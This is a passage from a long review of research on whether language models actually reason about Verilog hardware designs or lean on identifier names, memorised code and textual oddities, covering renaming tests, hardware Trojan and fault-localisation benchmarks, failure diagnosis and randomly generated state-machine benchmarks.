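The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose by almost ten points when the names became neutral, from 159 behaviours right to 188. Sixty wrong answers became right, but 31 right answers became wrong. Its invariance failure, the share of originally right answers that became wrong, was therefore 31/159, or 19.5%. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that renaming had simply helped.

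Aditi read 30 of the answers that had gone from right to wrong. In two, the model had merged several behaviours into one assertion, which broke the required format. The others had logical mistakes, such as leaving out the condition that an earlier branch was false, or turning an "or" into an "and".

If a model's answers before and after a rewrite were unrelated, its invariance failure would equal its overall error rate on the rewritten code. For DeepSeek under renaming, that error rate is 36.3%, while the actual invariance failure is 19.5%, about half as much. In the other five cases, invariance failure ranges from about 30% to 54% of the corresponding error rate. The models therefore kept much more of what they had got right than chance would predict, although some of those behaviours may be so easy that almost any method gets them right.

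Names also don't appear to matter more here than other features of the text. For both models, extra brackets did the most damage, though they carry no hints about a circuit's purpose. Renaming did about as much harm as changing the order of conditions. Part of the instability under renaming therefore probably comes from a general sensitivity to any edit, and someone who tested only renamed signals would wrongly attribute all of it to names.

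With 40 programs, the figures are rough. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's invariance failure under renaming runs from 8.8% to 30.6%, and its gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Aditi declines to conclude that the models don't understand the code, because the experiment measures whether answers change, not why. The answers could change because of how a model splits text into tokens, the coding styles it saw in training, the wording of the prompt, or the compression that let the models run on a laptop. That caution seems right, because the models were wrong on 30% to 47% of the original behaviours, so many of their right answers may have been close calls.

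### Misleading names in software

Researchers have tested the effect of renaming much more on ordinary software, and with newer models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict what short Python functions return, then replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated projects. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 99.2% to about 76% for GPT-5.2.

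The drop may not be specific to names, because GPT-5.2 fell to about the same level when Spiess and colleagues rewrote the code in other ways, and to about 80% when they left the code alone and changed only the inputs. The functions came from a public benchmark, so the 99% may partly reflect remembered answers, and any change to a familiar question could have disrupted the recall. The team used each model's default settings, so the two models may also have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered.

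In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested whether names help models recall answers. They gave models known programs with new inputs, chosen to make the correct outputs differ from the published ones, and counted how often the models still gave the published output. On one set of programming-contest solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with names made of lookalike characters, and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it nine, five and three times, and DeepSeek V3 never did. These counts are small, but they fit the idea that a familiar name can trigger a memorised answer. Renaming therefore tests for recall as well as for reliance on what names mean.

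Removing names has a different effect from replacing them with false ones. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed models a piece of code with two descriptions, the correct one and one of an unrelated piece of code, and asked which fitted. In the misleading version, the code shown also had the names from the unrelated piece.

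| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

Three of the four models did just as well, or almost as well, with neutral names, so the code alone was clearly enough for them to pick the right description. Yet with false names they picked the wrong one about a quarter of the time, which means the names sometimes overrode what they could work out from the code. An experiment with only the first two columns would not have shown this.

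*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found the same pattern in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, predicting the outputs of short programs. The model scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with neutral ones and 51.8% with misleading ones, whereas the average score of a group of students on the same programs hardly changed. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) found that other kinds of misleading text also lower scores. Changes to the natural-language text in and around the code lowered the scores of 17 models by more than 11 points on average.

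Renaming has much less effect when nearby code makes the answer clear. Shen and colleagues also asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, when a few lines of code were enough to determine it. Giving the variable a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by about three points at most, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Names probably matter most when a model has to combine information from many lines to reach an answer.

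All the models in Shen's study are from 2024 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's result suggests that some newer models depend far less on names, at least for short functions. But Spiess and colleagues drew their new names at random rather than choosing names that suggest a wrong answer.

### When is it wrong to rely on a name?

Engineers routinely rely on names, with good reason. A signal called `rst_n` is almost always a reset that acts when it is 0, so the suffix saves the reader from checking. When a module sends a signal to another module whose code is elsewhere, the signal's name may be the only clue to how it is used there. Names also show what the designer intended, so a mismatch between a name and the logic can reveal a bug.

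*RTLocating* (2026) tested whether small search models could find the block of code an engineer would need to edit for a requested change to OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. When neutral placeholders replaced the names, search methods that rely on text got markedly worse, while a method that follows the connections between signals declined less. A request to change the "watermark" of a buffer, for example, is much easier to place if a signal has that word in its name.

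A lower score with neutral names is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the model never read the logic. But a model that reads both the names and the logic has also lost some real help, and may make more slips for that reason, as a person would. To separate the two, the experimenter has to make the names and the logic disagree, as they did in the misnamed `up_counter`. Suppose the two lines inside the half adder become:

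```verilog
assign sum  = a ^ b;
assign cout = ~a & b;
```

This is a half subtractor, which computes a − b. The first output is the difference, and the second is 1 when the subtraction borrows. Only one `~` has changed, and the labels `sum` and `cout` are now wrong. When a and b are both 1, a half adder's `cout` is 1, but this circuit's is 0.

| Names | A model that goes by the names | A model that uses names but checks the logic |
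|---|---|---|
| Accurate (`difference`, `borrow`) | 0, correct | 0, correct |
| Neutral (`val_2`, `val_3`) | Has to guess | 0, perhaps with more slips |
| Misleading (`sum`, `cout`) | 1, wrong | 0, correct |

The last row distinguishes a model that depends on names from one that uses them to read the code faster but bases its answer on the logic. A model that depends on names will give the answer they imply even when the code contradicts it.

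The question still has to be about behaviour, and the tester has to score the part of the answer that describes it. In a case study of two programs, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept false variable names when it reconstructed scrambled code, though its comments usually described the operations correctly.

The hardware studies have mostly removed names rather than replacing them with false ones. In the closest test of a conflict between names and circuit, Yang and colleagues also gave VeriGround headers paired with the diagram of a different circuit. VeriGround refused 81% of these pairs and produced the circuit that matched the header in fewer than 1% of cases, so it had largely stopped following the names. But the team had trained it to refuse such pairs, and didn't report the same test for GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, which had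 done well from the header alone.

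## When models find faults in a design, are they reading the circuit?

A fault is a difference between what a design does and what it should do, so finding one can test whether a model reasons about the circuit. However, some faults also look odd as text, and a model could notice those without working out what the circuit does.

The faulty counter described earlier contains the line `else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;`. It is wrong in a counter that should go from 0 to 9 but right in one that should go from 0 to 10, so the line alone doesn't show whether there is a fault. By contrast, a block that corrupts a circuit's output after one arbitrary value arrives would look out of place in almost any design.

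Oddities like that can be signs of a hardware Trojan, malicious logic hidden in a design. A Trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the logic that does the harm. Chip companies buy many components from other firms as code, so a tool that could find Trojans by reading the code would be valuable.

### An early claim of understanding

In *LLM for SoC Security*, Saha, Tarek and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 28 designs that implement the encryption standard AES. The designs came from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with Trojans. The team first removed giveaway words such as "Trojan" and "trigger" from the code. In some tests, the team also gave the models background on Trojans in AES designs.

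| Model | Trojans detected, code only | Trojans detected, with background |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 275 tests | 45 of 275 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 175 of 216 (81%) | 99 of 108 (92%) |

The experiment can't support Saha and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4's results indicate "a deeper understanding of hardware designs and threats". The team reports no tests on Trojan-free designs, so a model that always reported a Trojan would have scored 100%. The hundreds of tests are repeats on at most 28 designs at different sampling temperatures. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from input length, since GPT-3.5 had trouble fitting a whole AES design into its context.

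The choice of designs is also a problem, because Trust-Hub's designs were public and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. Even if it hadn't, AES is a fixed standard with many public implementations, so a model that knows what AES code usually looks like could notice a block that doesn't belong. The test covered only AES, though the team suggests that GPT-4 could also find Trojans in other kinds of circuit.

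A smaller example in the same survey is more informative. The team gave GPT-4 a state machine with five states, s0 to s4, in which no other state leads to s3, and asked whether the design had any issues. GPT-4 pointed out that s3 was unreachable. This fault depends on where all the other states lead, so finding it takes more than spotting an odd line.

In the same answer, GPT-4 wrongly wrote that the reset signal, `resetn`, acts when it is 0, and quoted `if(resetn) curr_state <= s0;` as evidence. That line resets the machine when the signal is 1. GPT-4 seems to have read the transitions correctly but guessed the reset's behavior from its name, which follows the same convention as `rst_n`.

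### The same Trojans after a rewrite

In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) made 14 designs, each containing one Trojan, from three kinds of circuit: a 52-line memory controller, a 430-line serial communication module (UART) and a 768-line AES core. They posted the infected designs online only after the models' training cutoff, but the clean originals came from GitHub and may have been in the training data.

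The team then had a language model rewrite each design. The model gave internal signals arbitrary names, added redundant logic and rearranged the control logic. The team used simulation to check that the behaviour stayed the same.

| Model | Version | Trojans found, of 14 | False alarms | Flagged trigger lines that were right | Flagged payload lines that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 14 | 0 | 98% | 32% |
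| GPT-4o | Rewritten | 12 | 0 | 86% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 14 | 0 | 82% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rewritten | 14 | 0 | 73% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 14 | 4 | 72% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Rewritten | 12 | 6 | 72% | 25% |

With 14 designs, two extra misses could easily be chance. The false alarms are extra Trojans that a model reported in infected designs. As in the 2023 survey, the test included no clean designs, so it can't show how often a model would report a Trojan in one.

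Faruque and colleagues take Gemini's perfect score after the rewrite as evidence that it does more than compare the code with a memorised clean version. That seems fair, but a model could also pass by checking the code against the list of warning signs the team had supplied. The list included suspicious counters, rare conditions and unusual comparisons, and an unusual comparison is still unusual after renaming.

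The line-level results fit that explanation. A model scored a hit if it identified either the trigger or the payload, and all three models were much more accurate about triggers. A trigger's odd condition stands out, but a payload can look like an ordinary assignment, and recognising it means following the trigger's effect through the design. The models also often misjudged what a Trojan did. When asked whether a Trojan changed the circuit's function, leaked information or denied service, GPT-4o answered correctly for 10 of the 14 original designs and Gemini for 8.

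The team also reports that the models classified 87–92% of all lines correctly, but most lines are clean. In a 768-line design with 20 malicious lines, a model that flagged nothing would classify 97% of lines correctly. The paper leaves open whether the models have a real skill or are reacting to statistically unusual code.

Later work has trained separate classifiers on a model's internal states. *TrojanLoC* (2025) does this with more than 17,000 designs to predict which lines belong to a Trojan. According to a survey, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), working from raw Verilog has the advantage of preserving textual meaning and the intent behind variables, which are lost when a design is converted to a graph. Those cues can help an engineer, but they also let a detector succeed without following the logic.

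### Why a location is stronger evidence than a yes

A model that guesses whether a design is faulty has a 50% chance of being right, while one that guesses which of 3,760 lines contains the fault has a chance of about 0.03%. Asking for the location also shows when a model has flagged a faulty design because of something harmless elsewhere in it.

The score has to penalise flagging too much. Precision is the share of flagged lines that are faulty, recall is the share of faulty lines that the model flagged, and the usual combined score is

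F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model flags 20 lines and one of them is the only faulty line, its recall is 100%, its precision is 5% and its F1 is about 10%.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, tested current models on 413 security faults planted in 270 designs from open-source projects. The faulty designs average 17 files and 3,760 lines, and 331 of the faults involve a single line. For each one, simulation confirmed that the altered design broke a security requirement that the original had met. These are results for five of the nine models, with each task tested separately:

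| Model | Flagged as faulty | Right type among five guesses | Location F1, told that a fault exists | Repaired, told where and what it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 9% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 21% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 20% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79% | 24% | 33% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 9% | 21% | 73% |

Opus 5.5 flagged the most designs but was the worst of these five at finding the faults. With access to a catalogue of known hardware weaknesses, it flagged 91% of the faulty designs, but its five guesses included the right type only 26% of the time. When it had to detect, locate and repair in sequence with the same catalogue, its location F1 was under 5%. It must often have flagged a design for something other than the planted fault. It may have flagged some real weaknesses in the original code, but the benchmark doesn't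 check those.

A high detection rate may also mean that a model flags almost every design. Peng and colleagues say they evaluated detection on the 270 clean designs as well, but the published percentages seem to cover only the faulty ones. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's 67.07% matches 277 of the 413 faulty designs, but no whole number out of all 683 designs gives that figure. They publish no separate false-alarm rate. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model raised false alarms on two modules with no known weaknesses because it mistook intended behaviour for a security problem.

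GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern. It flagged fewer faulty designs, but once told that a fault existed, its recall averaged 89% and its precision 64%. Guessing would score far lower in designs of this size. The model could have inferred that a protection no longer held, or detected that a line differed from the public original, which it may have seen in training.

Two further results help a little in deciding between these. Giving the models the security requirements raised location F1 by an average of 11 points, and also naming the type of weakness added almost nothing. This suggests that the models compare the code with what it is supposed to do, although a requirement probably also narrows the search by pointing to the signals involved. The weakness catalogue improved every model's guesses about the type, but in the sequential test it improved location for only four of the nine models.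 Naming a type therefore seems to depend more on resemblance to known examples than locating a fault does.

These scores also depend too much on the set-up to rank the models. Astra's location F1 was 69% when it only had to locate the fault, but 22% when it worked through the whole sequence. Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 33% to 55% with the same change.

The high repair scores are weaker evidence of analysis than they look. The test gave the models the faulty lines, the type of weakness and the requirements, and most faults involved one line. The task was therefore close to writing a short piece of code from a description.

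### Comparing the code with its original

In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models find planted faults by comparing texts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 faults that the organisers of hardware security competitions had planted in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. A detector given only a list of differences between the faulty code and the original found 83% of the faults. Three others, given the full faulty code and related material retrieved from the original project, found 75–77%.

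The team then rewrote the faulty code without changing its behaviour and confirmed this with equivalence checking. They tested two of the detectors again:

| Detector | Faults found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences, before | 83% | 67% |
| List of differences, after full rewrite | 54% | 16% |
| Retrieved code and weakness catalogue, before | 77% | 69% |
| Retrieved code and weakness catalogue, after full rewrite | 49% | 15% |

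The detector with retrieved code went from making fewer than half as many false reports as correct ones to making more than five times as many. Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models react to textual differences instead of reasoning about security. The false reports do show that the models often failed to recognise that rewrites were harmless, and so failed to work out what the code does.

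It's less clear that comparison is the models' only method. Every detector had some access to the original code, so the experiment didn't test what a model can find without it. A detector that sees only the differences can do little except treat each new one as a possible fault. The rewriting also deliberately added harmless changes and scattered the clues to each fault, which would make the task harder for a careful engineer too. Testing whether the models have another method would require giving them the faulty code alone, before and after the rewrite. *SecRTL-Bench* comes closer to this because it doesn't supply the original, but its designs are public, so a model could still compare the faulty code with a version it remembers.

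### Explaining why a design failed

A model can also start from a known failure and look for its cause. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, gave four models 34 faulty designs, each with the error message it had produced. Nineteen failed in synthesis and 15 in simulation. Each model explained each failure five times, and the researchers graded the answers by hand. These are the shares that were correct and complete:

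| Model | Synthesis errors | Simulation errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 87% |

The synthesis errors include missing semicolons and undeclared signals. The prompt gave the error message and line number, so a model could often explain the error without knowing what the circuit was for. A simulation message gives only a symptom, such as a carry of 0 instead of the expected 1. GPT-3.5 performed very differently on the two tasks.

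The three stronger models did well on both, but most of the designs were simple and many were textbook circuits. One was a full adder, which adds three bits using two half adders. It should output a carry if either half adder produces one, so the two carries should go through an OR gate. The faulty design used AND. GPT-3.5 blamed a nonexistent conflict between signals. DeepSeek R1 found the wrong gate and explained that the circuit would output a carry only when both half adders produced one. The graders gave its answer full marks.

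The two half adders can never both produce a carry. If the first produces a carry, its sum is 0, so the second cannot produce one. The faulty circuit's carry output is therefore always 0. DeepSeek R1's explanation was correct, but a model could write it by comparing the code with a textbook full adder. Asking which inputs make the faulty circuit output a carry would better test whether the model had worked out what this circuit does.

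### How much of a diagnosis is memory?

*Memorization, Retrieval, and Reasoning in LLM-Driven EDA*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures memorisation by language models working on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Signals in an FPGA must arrive at each register within a set window around the clock tick, and a path that misses the window is a timing violation. The study's system, TimingLLM, combines a language model with a searchable store of knowledge about timing problems.

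The study covered 658 violations in 12 designs and attributes about 68% of correct diagnoses on common violation types to memorisation. Retrieval mattered most for rare types, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped only when a problem involved several constraints at once.

The abstract gives the 68% "under our attribution metric" without defining the metric. The definition matters because we can't tell from a correct diagnosis alone how the system reached it. For example, if the metric counts a diagnosis as memorised when it resembles a known case, most diagnoses of common violations will count as memorised, even if the system reached them another way.

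It's also unclear which part of the system the figure describes. *Toward Intelligent Static Timing Analysis Agents* (Elsayed, 2026) presents TimingLLM with the same numbers of violations and designs. In that version, a random forest (a conventional classifier made of many decision trees) classifies the cause from ten features of the violation, and templates supply the fix. The process takes less than 3 milliseconds per violation, far too little time for a large language model to write out a diagnosis.

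The classifier scored perfectly on paths between parts of a chip that run on different clocks, a feature a timing report can show directly. It scored only 24% on hold violations, where a signal changes too soon after the clock tick, because its features left out the physical layout. If the conference study used the same classifier, its 68% is little evidence of what a language model has memorized. Even if the language model made the diagnoses there, interpreting the figure would require a defined metric and a comparison with cases known to be absent from training.

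### Which results depend on behaviour?

Models cannot have memorized circuits that are newly generated for a test. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly generated state machines and arithmetic pipelines and asked models to write an assertion about each. A formal tool then tried to prove the assertion. GPT-4o wrote an assertion that held for 37% of the state machines in a single attempt, and at least one that held for 90% of them in five attempts.

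The prover accepts any true statement, however weak. For one machine with four states, GPT-4o wrote that state S2 always leads to S0, S1 or S3. This is true, but it rules out only that the machine stays in S2. Another of its attempts included the conditions for each transition but checked them one clock tick too late, so the proof failed. This attempt scored worse even though it used more of the circuit's logic.

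The published results can be sorted by whether a model could get them without working out behaviour:

| Result | A way to get it without working out behaviour |
|---|---|
| Flagging a faulty design | Objecting to almost every design |
| Naming the type of fault | Matching a fragment to a known example |
| Explaining a synthesis error | Reading the message and the line it points to |
| Locating a Trojan's trigger | Recognising an unusual condition |
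| Locating a one-line fault in a public design | Remembering the original |
| Explaining a fault in a textbook circuit | Comparing it with the textbook version |
| Finding an unreachable state | Hard to do without following the transitions |
| Proving a detailed property of a new circuit | Hard to do without following the logic |

GPT-6 Astra's ability to locate faults is the most impressive of these results and also one of the hardest to interpret. A harder version of the test would use unpublished designs and faults like `cnt >= 10`, where the same line is right under one specification and wrong under another. A model would have to flag the line only when the specification made it wrong, which it couldn't do just by remembering the original design or recognizing suspicious code.

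## Can models handle circuits that nobody has written before?

A newly written circuit rules out word-for-word recall, but most new circuits are new in only one or two respects, and a model can reuse what it knows about the rest. For example, a counter that goes from 0 to 9 and starts again is almost certainly in every model's training data. An experimenter could move away from it in several ways:

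| What is new | Example | What a model could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same counter, described in another style | The whole design |
| Date | A counter from a project published last month | The whole design, if older projects contain a similar one |
| Function | A counter that skips 4 | All but a line or two |
| Structure | Ten states with randomly drawn transitions | The general layout of a state machine |
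| Size | A random machine with sixty states instead of ten | Whatever method works for ten |

### New wording and new dates

The easiest way to change a problem is to reword it. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang and colleagues had one language model rewrite each problem's description in a new style, such as a tutorial or a formal specification, while another checked that the meaning stayed the same. They call a model overfitted to a problem if it solves the original version but fails the rewritten one.

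Wang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-5.4 in their later benchmark, *RTL-BenchLS*. The model's score rose by 1.3 points on VerilogEval and 2.0 on RTLLM, and fell by 1.3 on the new benchmark. On VerilogEval, it failed six problems that it had solved in the original wording and solved eight that it had failed, which looks like ordinary variation between attempts. GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording of these problems, but it might still recognise the circuit behind the new description and recall a design for it.

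*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) relies on recent designs instead. Its problems come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many people's small designs in shared production runs. Tiny Tapeout has two to five runs a year, and the team plans to add the projects from each new run and drop older ones when necessary.

The team downloaded 1,572 projects from seven runs and removed one module at a time. The model has to write the missing module from the rest of the project, without a description. People often resubmit a design to a later run, so the team kept only the oldest of any near-copies it found, to keep old designs from passing as new ones. The team also dropped every problem where the equivalence checker couldn't match the reference solution with itself, which left 1,114 problems.

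The best of the eleven open models tested, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, solved 23.4%. Pass rates depended heavily on the checker. For three models that the team examined, the projects' own testbenches passed 95–97% of the code that compiled. Equivalence checking passed only about 27% of Qwen3-Coder's code that compiled. The median testbench contained a single assertion, so most hardly checked the outputs.

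If models were recalling particular projects, they should do best on the oldest ones, which have had the most time to enter training data. These are the percentages that four of the models solved:

| Production run, oldest first | Qwen3-Coder 480B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT06 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| TT07 | 28.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| TT08 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 20.9 |
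| TT09 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| TT10 IHP-02 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
| TT10 IHP-25a | 28.6 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| TTSKY25a | 19.2 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

All four models did worst on the oldest run, and none declined steadily on the later ones. The runs may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't rule out recall, but there is no sign that recall raised the scores much.

A project's recent date is weak evidence that its circuits are new, because a project from last month can contain an ordinary counter or a module copied from an older source. The team looked for duplicates only within Tiny Tapeout. The low scores are also hard to interpret, since the rest of a project may not determine what the missing module does. For example, if the module stores the message for a display, that message may not appear anywhere else in the project. Qwen3-Coder's answers matched 67% of the reference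 logic on average, so many of its failures were partly right.

### Familiar circuits with altered behaviour

In *LiveVerilogEval*, Young, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the behavior of the 206 circuits in the second versions of VerilogEval and RTLLM. GPT-4o mini proposed ten changes to each design, such as a logical error or a shift in timing, and the team selected four. Other language models then made the altered designs and wrote descriptions of them. A model that recalls the original solution should fail, because the altered circuit behaves differently.

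To check that a description was accurate, the team had DeepSeek-V3.1 try ten times to write the circuit from that description, with the original design and the change as extra help. A solver compared each attempt with the altered circuit. This process left 73 problems from only 23 of the original designs.

Young and colleagues report "significant performance degradation" compared with the older tests. Their own results don't support this. The fairest comparison is between the 23 original problems and the altered versions of the same designs, in percent solved at the first attempt:

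| Model | VerilogEval, 15 originals | Altered versions | RTLLM, 8 originals | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.6 | 70.9 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 70.9 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
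| GPT-4o mini | 46.6 | 58.2 | 37.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

The nine models' average score fell from 65% to 64% on the VerilogEval designs, with six models scoring lower and three higher. The average rose from 42% to 47% on the RTLLM designs, where six models scored higher and three lower.

GPT-5's fall from 93.3% on the original problems to 72.6% on the altered versions looks like the strongest evidence of memorisation, though it could be due to chance. The first score is 14 problems out of 15, so the 95% interval for GPT-5's true score on such problems runs from about 68% to almost 100%, which includes 72.6%. The strongest models fell and the weakest rose, which chance alone tends to produce when the first measurement uses only 15 problems.

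The team's selection of problems also hides any decline. Young and colleagues acknowledge that an altered problem entered the test only after a model had solved it, so the test leaves out problems the models couldn't solve. This selection probably favours DeepSeek-V3.1 in particular, because DeepSeek made the qualifying attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 also had the largest rise on the RTLLM designs, from 37.5% to 66.7%.

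The scores on the altered circuits are still informative. GPT-5 solved about 40 of the 55 altered VerilogEval problems, and none of those solutions could be the published one. But a model could have started from the familiar design and edited it to fit the description, which is template retrieval with one extra step. Checking the wrong answers with a solver would show how often a model skipped the edit. If a wrong answer was equivalent to the original circuit, the model had probably recalled the original and ignored the change. Young and colleagues had the tools for this check but don't report it.

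### State machines drawn at random

Designs without a familiar original leave less to edit. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FSM*, generate state machines from scratch:

1. A program draws a random graph of states and transitions. It arranges the states in phases, each with one entry and one exit, and links the phases in a loop so that every state is reachable. It then adds random branches, backward jumps and transitions from a state to itself.
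2. GPT-5 invents an application that fits the graph and names the states and signals. The team discards the result unless its transitions are exactly those of the graph.
3. A conversion tool turns the machine into reference code mechanically, and another program writes a testbench that exercises every transition at least once.
4. GPT-5 describes the machine in English without giving the names of its states.
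5. A language model rebuilds the machine from the description, and a solver compares the two. The team discards the problem if it finds a difference.

Of 1,500 candidates, 1,085 passed both checks, and the team randomly chose 1,000 for the benchmark. The machines have between 4 and 59 states.

One of them became a controller that reads from a flash memory chip. Once the address is ready, the controller has to configure the memory if a signal called `need_qe` is 1, and otherwise issue the read command straight away. In Verilog, this part could be:

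```verilog
MODE_CHECK:
  if (addr_ready && need_qe)
    next = SET_QUAD_MODE;
  else if (addr_ready && !need_qe)
    next = ISSUE_READ_CMD;
```

The team tested 18 models. These are the scores of five of them when they wrote the code directly from the description, with one attempt per problem:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 4–14 | 14–27 | 27–59 |
| Average number of transitions | 12 | 32 | 65 |
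| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80.2% | 54.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 55.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4% | 26.4% | 9.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70% of the largest machines completely right. Word-for-word recall can't explain that result, because nobody had drawn these graphs before, and a single standard template can't explain it either. But every model did worse on larger machines, and Wu and colleagues conclude that even the strongest decline sharply as complexity grows.

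#### Accuracy per transition

Scores could fall on large machines because a model's method breaks down or simply because there are more chances to slip. Wu and colleagues don't separate the two explanations, but their published scores allow a rough calculation. Treating each of the n transitions as one independent step, as in the earlier formula pⁿ, gives an accuracy per transition of

p = (score)^(1/n).

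For Claude's hard problems, this is 0.700^(1/65.39), or about 99.5%. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.7% | 98.2% | 97.3% |

Claude's accuracy per transition hardly changes with the size of the machine. Its lower scores on large machines are about what we would expect if it applied the same procedure at every size and rarely made a mistake. GPT-5's accuracy per transition is nearly as consistent across sizes.

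DeepSeek-V3.1 does get worse on the hard problems. It solved only 9% of them, compared with the roughly 29% it would have solved at its medium rate of 98.1%. Either it lost track of the larger machines or it had trouble producing so much code. The reference designs for the hard problems average 501 lines, and the team limited each answer to 16,384 tokens.

Another part of the experiment helps decide between these explanations. The models also described each machine as a structured list of states and transitions, which the conversion tool turned into Verilog. DeepSeek solved 24.9% of the hard problems this way. Its implied accuracy per transition was 97.7% on easy problems, 98.0% on medium ones and 97.9% on hard ones, with no breakdown on the hard problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 98.8% at all three levels. Evidently, both models could work out the transitions of a large machine about as reliably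 as those of a small one, and their extra failures came from writing the machine out as a long Verilog file.

The calculation is approximate because it treats errors as independent, although a model that misreads one rule may get several transitions wrong. It also uses the average number of transitions at each level and counts syntax errors and wrong outputs as transition errors.

The solver check is a more serious complication, because it removed more of the large machines. About 96% of the small machines passed it, compared with 82% of the medium ones and 62% of the large ones, so the hard problems include only large machines that a model had already rebuilt once. Even if Claude had failed every machine that the check removed, its accuracy per transition would still be close to constant, at about 99.2% for small machines and 98.7% for both medium and large ones.

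#### How much is there to work out?

The descriptions in *LLM-FSM* spell out every transition but leave out the state names, so a model must take some care to match each sentence to the right states. It doesn't have to work out what the machine will do over time. A constant accuracy per transition is consistent with a model that translates the description one requirement at a time. This method works for machines of any structure, but it requires less understanding of the circuit than predicting the outputs or finding a fault would.

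Results on a different set of designs suggest that details missing from a description add more difficulty than the length of the design. *CorrectRTL* (2026) introduces ScaleBench, a set of 200 designs that average 120 lines, with descriptions that its team checked by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 20.5% of them, compared with 70% of the 501-line state machines. ScaleBench's circuits are probably more varied, whereas a state machine repeats the same few constructions for every state. The designs are larger than VerilogEval's, but they come from an existing dataset, so they are not necessarily new.

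The applications that GPT-5 invented may have helped the models as well. For example, a model can predict from how flash memory controllers usually work that configuration comes before reading. Such predictions can't supply 65 random transitions, but they could help a model detect when it has misread one. Repeating the test with neutral names and no application would show how much the applications help.

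### Does practice on small machines carry over?

Wu and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models on Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers, including its written reasoning, for 80% of the easy and medium problems. The training included no hard problems, so machines of that size were new to the models. They tested the models on the remaining 20% of each level, about 67 problems.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
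|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.9 → 31.3% | 4.5 → 10.4% | 0.0 → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.4 → 14.9% | 6.0 → 16.4% | 4.5 → 7.5% |
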